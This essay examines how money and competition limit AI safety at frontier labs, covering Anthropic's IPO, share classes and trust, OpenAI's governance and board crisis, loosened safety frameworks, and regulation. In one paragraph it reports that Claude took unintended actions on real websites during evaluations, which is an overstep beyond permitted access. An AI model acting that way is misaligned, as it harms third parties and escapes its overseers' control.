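| 60 days, the lower figure proposed for the law | 360 days |
| 90 days, the higher figure | 540 days |

Amodei has said that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. By that standard, the law might be barely enough, but Anthropic's own rule falls far short. Even these totals overstate the time gained, because researchers could keep using older models during each wait. Still, the rule and the delay have another benefit, because a company that accepts a disadvantage before its rivals do gives them some reason to believe it would keep an agreement.

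Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks even a year or two of slowdown is too little. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years, and America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so China would have to slow down too. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate. He would have it resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then go as slowly as it could without losing.

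The United States has made a small start on negotiating with China. Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents. But The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump turned down wider cooperation, despite progress at his summit with Xi Jinping. Bengio recalls that the United States offered to put the atomic bomb under international control in 1946, but within a year the plan had failed because neither side would leave the race first.

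## What limits the pull of money?

A frontier developer that slows down still has to pay for the computers it ordered when it expected to go fast. It also disappoints its shareholders, who include many of its own staff. OpenAI and Anthropic foresaw this pressure and adopted unusual corporate structures, public promises and safety frameworks to resist it.

### The price of going slower

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the company expects to net about $117 billion from the offering and a private share sale alongside it. It has committed to spending roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of that is due in the twelve months after September 2026.

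Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. At that rate, a year's revenue would not quite cover a year's commitments, even before salaries. Revenue had grown by 45% in three months, so the company can probably pay its bills if it keeps growing, but it has left itself little room to stop.

Some of Anthropic's financing also depends on growth. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The chipmaker Broadcom offers $42 billion in loans towards Anthropic's chip rent. The 9% interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash, so if Anthropic borrowed the full amount at once and repaid nothing, it would owe about $65 billion after five years. Zinner notes that suppliers have contractual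 rights that their shares don't give them, but there is no sign that any supplier has used those rights to pressure the company.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what caution costs. Growth of 45% a quarter is about 19% every six weeks. If all of that growth came from new models and Anthropic's whole schedule slipped by six weeks, its revenue at any later date would be about 16% lower than without the delay, a loss of nearly $4 billion in a quarter when it expected $24 billion. The true cost of the six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November is probably much smaller, because customers also buy more of the models they already have.

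Anthropic could afford such a loss. Mowshowitz calculates that before it went public it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. But by his reading of the prospectus, the document that describes a company to prospective investors, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic has therefore sold shares on the basis of a plan that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks is dangerous to carry out too fast and wants a law to slow down.

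Employees have a direct financial stake in the outcome. Some Anthropic staff had already sold shares privately, and the flotation could turn "tens or even hundreds" of paper millionaires and billionaires into real ones, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. If a safety researcher held $5 million in shares and thought a pause would cut the price by a fifth, they would expect to lose $1 million by successfully arguing for one. Many would still argue for it, but a company can't assume that all would.

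OpenAI faces the same pressure and is also preparing to go public. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reports that a funding round in May valued Anthropic at $965 billion, above OpenAI for the first time. Investors who can buy shares in either company will compare the two companies' growth every quarter, which gives each company another reason to avoid falling behind.

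### Capped profits

OpenAI first tried to limit the pull of money by capping investors' profits. From 2019 it raised money through a for-profit subsidiary that its nonprofit controlled. The earliest investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. The nonprofit would get everything above the caps.

Such a high cap hardly weakens an investor's desire for profit until the company has become one of the most successful in history. It has more effect on who gets the money after that. OpenAI abolished the caps in October 2025, when it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has a 26% stake instead of a claim to the profits above the caps.

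Suppose that the caps had added up to $100 billion. The nonprofit would then have received the following amounts under each arrangement.

| Total profits paid out | Nonprofit's share with caps | Nonprofit's share with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Nothing | $26 billion |
| $135 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $260 billion |

The new arrangement is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI is only moderately successful, but much worse if AGI makes the company enormously rich, which is the outcome the caps were designed for. Under the caps, the nonprofit would have received nothing until investors had received a great deal. Now it gains $26 billion for every $100 billion added to OpenAI's value. The nonprofit is supposed to hold the company back, but it would lose money if doing so lowered that value.

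### November 2023

The nonprofit's board could also dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, and it dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. The directors said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave the public few details.

Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Investors pressed for Altman's return. Employees had money at stake too. A planned deal would have let them sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the company would have been worth far less without its chief executive or most of its staff. Money was not the only motive. Rosie Campbell, for example, signed because she thought Microsoft would care even less about safety.

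Altman came back after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The board had kept its legal power to dismiss him, but OpenAI's value lay in its staff and in computers that Microsoft supplied, and the board controlled neither. If it had let the company collapse, the same people would have built the same technology at Microsoft, with no nonprofit overseeing them.

*Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that an independent review later blamed a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. The two are hard to separate, because directors who can't believe what the chief executive tells them about safety reviews also have a safety problem. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, said on a podcast in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes several times, and that the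 board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Tasha McCauley, another of those directors, said in her deposition for Musk v. Altman that he had wrongly claimed that a model could skip the safety board.

The law scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that the guardians of a company's mission may harm that mission by doing too much. Critics usually fear that they will do too little. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it let a self-appointing board protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced that it would stop the sale of its ice cream by an Israeli licensee. After a long fight, Unilever gave the licensee a permanent right to sell the ice cream, and later spun off its whole ice-cream business. Fried and Reiter see a similar outcome at OpenAI, where the directors tried to make the company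 safer but ended up with Altman still in charge and the most safety-minded people gone.

The comparison is fair about the result but less so about the cause. Ilya Sutskever and others left after the crisis, but the Superalignment team may have been short of chips before it. Fried and Reiter also count Mira Murati among the safety-minded researchers who left, although she reportedly helped refuse that team more chips. Nobody knows how OpenAI would have behaved if the board had done nothing. The board might also have kept the support of more employees if it had published its evidence on the first day, so the episode doesn't prove that every such attempt must fail.

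### OpenAI's new structure

The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also stop the release of a model, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Fried and Reiter add that the company's directors must ignore investors' interests on matters of safety and security. On paper, this protects a public purpose more strongly than most companies ever have.

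The choice of directors is a weaker part of the arrangement. By May 2026 all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so the foundation was mostly supervising itself. Jesse Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that Altman selected the current board himself. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has tried to reduce the problem. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the foundation in September 2026 with no vote on the company's board.

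Under OpenAI's safety framework, an internal group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether to release it. The committee does not make the initial decision and has to step in to reverse it. In 2023 the directors complained that they could not rely on what the chief executive told them. A committee that meets occasionally would have the same problem unless it had its own access to the test results.

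Staff and investors also might not accept a decision by the committee to halt a release. Delaying a single model would be easier to defend than dismissing a popular chief executive, which is an improvement on 2023. But if the committee halted a flagship model for a year, employees could again threaten to leave.

### Anthropic's trust after the flotation

Anthropic's founders designed the company's structure before they needed large sums from investors. The central part is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company and choose a majority of its directors. The flotation added a second centre of power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of share.

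| Class | Main holders | Share in profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote between them |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires it |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The trust | No | Elects a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | A few special matters |

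Outside investors can therefore demand almost nothing by voting. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic, but their shares have no general vote. Public shareholders can't win a vote that the founders agree to oppose. This protects Anthropic from the usual threat to a listed company, that investors will replace its managers to raise profits. Lenders, suppliers and staff can still put pressure on the company, as can the founders' own wish to win.

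The founders have given up some of that interest. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), each has pledged to give away 80% of their shares. They own about 240 million shares each, worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price of $83, so a founder who keeps the pledge will have about $4 billion left. Beyond that, more money can hardly change a founder's life, though it could still matter to one who wants to fund good causes. Amodei has never given personal wealth as his reason for staying in front, and the pledge doesn't weaken his argument that Anthropic has more influence when it leads.

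Only the trust could overrule the founders, but it can fill only three of the board's seven seats without anyone's approval. The founders' votes decide another three. For the seventh, the trust proposes a director, but the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the choice to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee.

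In a serious dispute the board could therefore split three against three, and the staff would decide whether the trust got its seventh director. Mowshowitz concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. They can at least deny it a secure majority. The blogger loops (2026) explains in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties under the charter in force before the company went public. If that rule still applies, he would have the deciding vote if the seventh seat were empty.

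This arrangement formalises what happened at OpenAI in 2023, when the staff settled a dispute between the board and the chief executive. It may favour caution at Anthropic, where Jacob Coxon's colleagues publicly backed him. But those employees own shares that would probably lose value if the trust stopped an important release, and the people most worried about AI may have left by then.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says that the trust can stop company decisions. It could do so only through its directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), on the blog Popular AI, reports that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over strategy or daily management. The trustees receive advance notice of some major steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model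 to someone else, and could replace directors who approved such a step. The prospectus doesn't make clear who would have the final say on releasing a powerful but dangerous model.

Much also depends on who the trustees are. The founders helped choose the first ones, and trustees choose their own successors. The four in office when Anthropic went public were a global health executive, a national security specialist, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees may be well able to resist commercial pressure, but they would still depend on Anthropic's researchers to tell them when a model was dangerous.

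In May, Fried and Reiter thought Anthropic's design safer than OpenAI's because it had a "kill switch" that let a large majority of shareholders abolish the trust. They argued that guardians who know investors can dismiss them will not go too far. For anyone who worries about the influence of profit, the switch is a defect, since investors could use it when the trust was costing them most. The flotation may have changed this, but the trust's founding agreement was still unpublished in October. If the switch remains and the founders' 50.1% counts towards the majority, other shareholders can't use it without the founders, which makes the founders a much greater threat to the trust than Wall Street.

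The founders' special share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in their joint company for 90 days. After that, the trust would be the strongest force on the board. The trust is designed to be independent, but nobody has yet seen it oppose the founders in public.

### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

Corporate structures determine who can say no to commercial pressure. OpenAI's Charter went further by promising to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that was close to AGI and start helping it. The Charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

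OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to building AGI would remove a serious competitor at the most dangerous moment. Its legal structure seems to permit this, since directors may put safety ahead of investors. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is close and safety-conscious enough, and it can also avoid the promise by claiming to be ahead. When Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, he was in effect saying that no rival had got there first.

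Anthropic is the obvious candidate for OpenAI's help because it emphasizes safety and has leading models, but OpenAI has given no sign that it is considering helping Anthropic. OpenAI may sincerely doubt that Anthropic is safer or closer to AGI, and outsiders can't show that it is wrong because it has never published a test for either.

*Our principles*, from April 2026, leaves out the promise, though OpenAI has not formally withdrawn it, since the Charter stayed on its website. A company that still meant to keep the promise would have had good reason to repeat it in a new statement of principles, particularly as AGI seemed to be getting closer. The omission doesn't prove that OpenAI has abandoned the promise, but it would be unwise to rely on it.

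OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings, changing the goal from AI that "safely benefits humanity" to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The change attracted more attention than it deserves. The Charter had used nearly the same words as the new version since 2018, and Fried told Gioino that the change would make little difference because the state attorneys general still require the foundation to attend to safety. Losing the promise to help a rival would matter much more, because that promise committed OpenAI to something expensive.

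### When the safety frameworks require a pause

The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, was almost as demanding. It committed Anthropic to pause training more powerful models whenever it did not have safeguards ready for their abilities. This commitment did not depend on what other companies did, except in an extreme emergency.

Anthropic then loosened the promise in stages. In October 2024 it added that it might lower its requirements if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without similar safeguards, because its own contribution to the danger would be small. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause and separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under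 this version, Anthropic would delay development if it had a significant lead over its competitors and considered the risk of catastrophe serious.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework moved in the same direction. The December 2023 version had no exception based on what rivals did. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

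The argument for both changes is reasonable, since the world may be no safer if one company stops and a less careful one carries on. But Anthropic's condition applies only when it has a significant lead, which is when a delay would harm it least. If two companies were level, neither would have to stop under such a rule. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, developers with a narrow lead are tempted to drop their precautions.

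If OpenAI rates a model "critical", its framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. GPT-6 Astra got that rating, yet OpenAI began training a much more powerful model six days before Astra's release. This did not necessarily break the framework, which allows work to continue once safeguards are good enough. But OpenAI decides whether they are, so even its most serious rating does not guarantee a pause.

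Both companies have since made some firmer commitments. Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic adopted its 14-day wait and delayed its next model without requiring other companies to do the same, which makes his reading look a little too pessimistic. These steps are much smaller than the pause it promised in 2023, but they take effect without anyone having to judge which company is ahead.

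### Restraint that cost something

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is better evidence than the limits described above, which a sceptic could say exist only on paper. In April 2026 it found that the model was unusually good at hacking and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Two months passed before it put a model of the same class on general sale, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

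Anthropic gave up two months of ordinary sales of its best product. The decision also brought it publicity, which critics suspected was the purpose. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. The danger was therefore real, but the restriction only delayed Anthropic's income from the model.

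In October 2026 Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations, after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. The decision brought in no customers, and it makes tests slower to build and less realistic, because models that will work on the open internet have to be tested on imitations of it. Anthropic had let the problem happen, and it was protecting its reputation as well as other people's websites, but it accepted that its own research would be harder.

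Anthropic faced clearer consequences in February 2026, when it refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk. The dispute was about how a customer may use AI, not about building AGI safely, so it is only indirect evidence here. Still, it shows that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes accept a large commercial risk for a principle.

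OpenAI took comparable steps when it paused training and locked away its prototype after the attack on Hugging Face. It probably lost little by locking away the prototype, since it had no plans to release that model. In all these cases the developers gave up weeks or months, or one use of a model. Neither has yet given up its place among the leaders for the sake of safety, a step that the Charter and the first Responsible Scaling Policy contemplated.

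### Does revenue pay for safety?

The companies argue that money helps safety more than it harms it, because only a company with customers can pay for the models and chips that alignment research needs. A laboratory that refused to compete would soon be studying obsolete systems.

Anthropic has put 846.8 million of its shares, worth about $70 billion at the flotation's offer price, into a Public Benefit Fund. That is more than any government has spent on making AI safe. The founders' pledges come to over $110 billion more. But the fund doesn't have to spend its money on safety, and its value rises and falls with Anthropic's shares, so the good causes it supports will also gain when the company grows quickly.

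Safety research can also fall behind even as its budget grows. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing and uses 10 for safety research. Three years later it has 1,000 units and uses 50 for safety. Its managers can truthfully say they have increased the safety budget fivefold, but the computing used for everything else has grown more than tenfold, from 90 units to 950. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether safety gets harder as models get larger, and Anthropic's own researchers think it probably gets harder as models surpass people.

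OpenAI's treatment of the Superalignment team is the best-documented test of the argument, and it went badly. Revenue makes safety research possible, but someone still has to make sure the money goes there. A company could do that by publishing each year how much of its computing it uses for safety research.

### Limits from outside

Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist in 2024 that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. If they are right, the limits that matter most are those a company can't relax on its own.

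Delaware law requires Anthropic's directors to balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects, and its public purpose, "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". This protects directors who choose caution from lawsuits by investors. It protects the public much less when directors favour speed, because only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty.

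Securities law now applies to Anthropic as well. Investors can sue a listed company that misleads them, so Anthropic's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning is useful to the public, but it also protects the company, because shareholders who knew of a danger when they bought will find it hard to claim later that they were misled about it.

California's SB 53 goes further and makes safety frameworks binding, but a developer can still weaken its own framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The law is therefore better at making companies follow the frameworks they publish than at keeping those frameworks demanding.

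OpenAI's agreement with the state's attorney general is harder to escape because the company can't change it alone. Fried suspects that OpenAI might try to renegotiate if the structure put off investors in its own public offering. He told Gioino that "Sam Altman seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants".

The European Union has the strongest powers over the models themselves. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue. For a company with annual revenue of $67 billion, that is about $2 billion. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, but it can't stop the company from training the next one in the United States.
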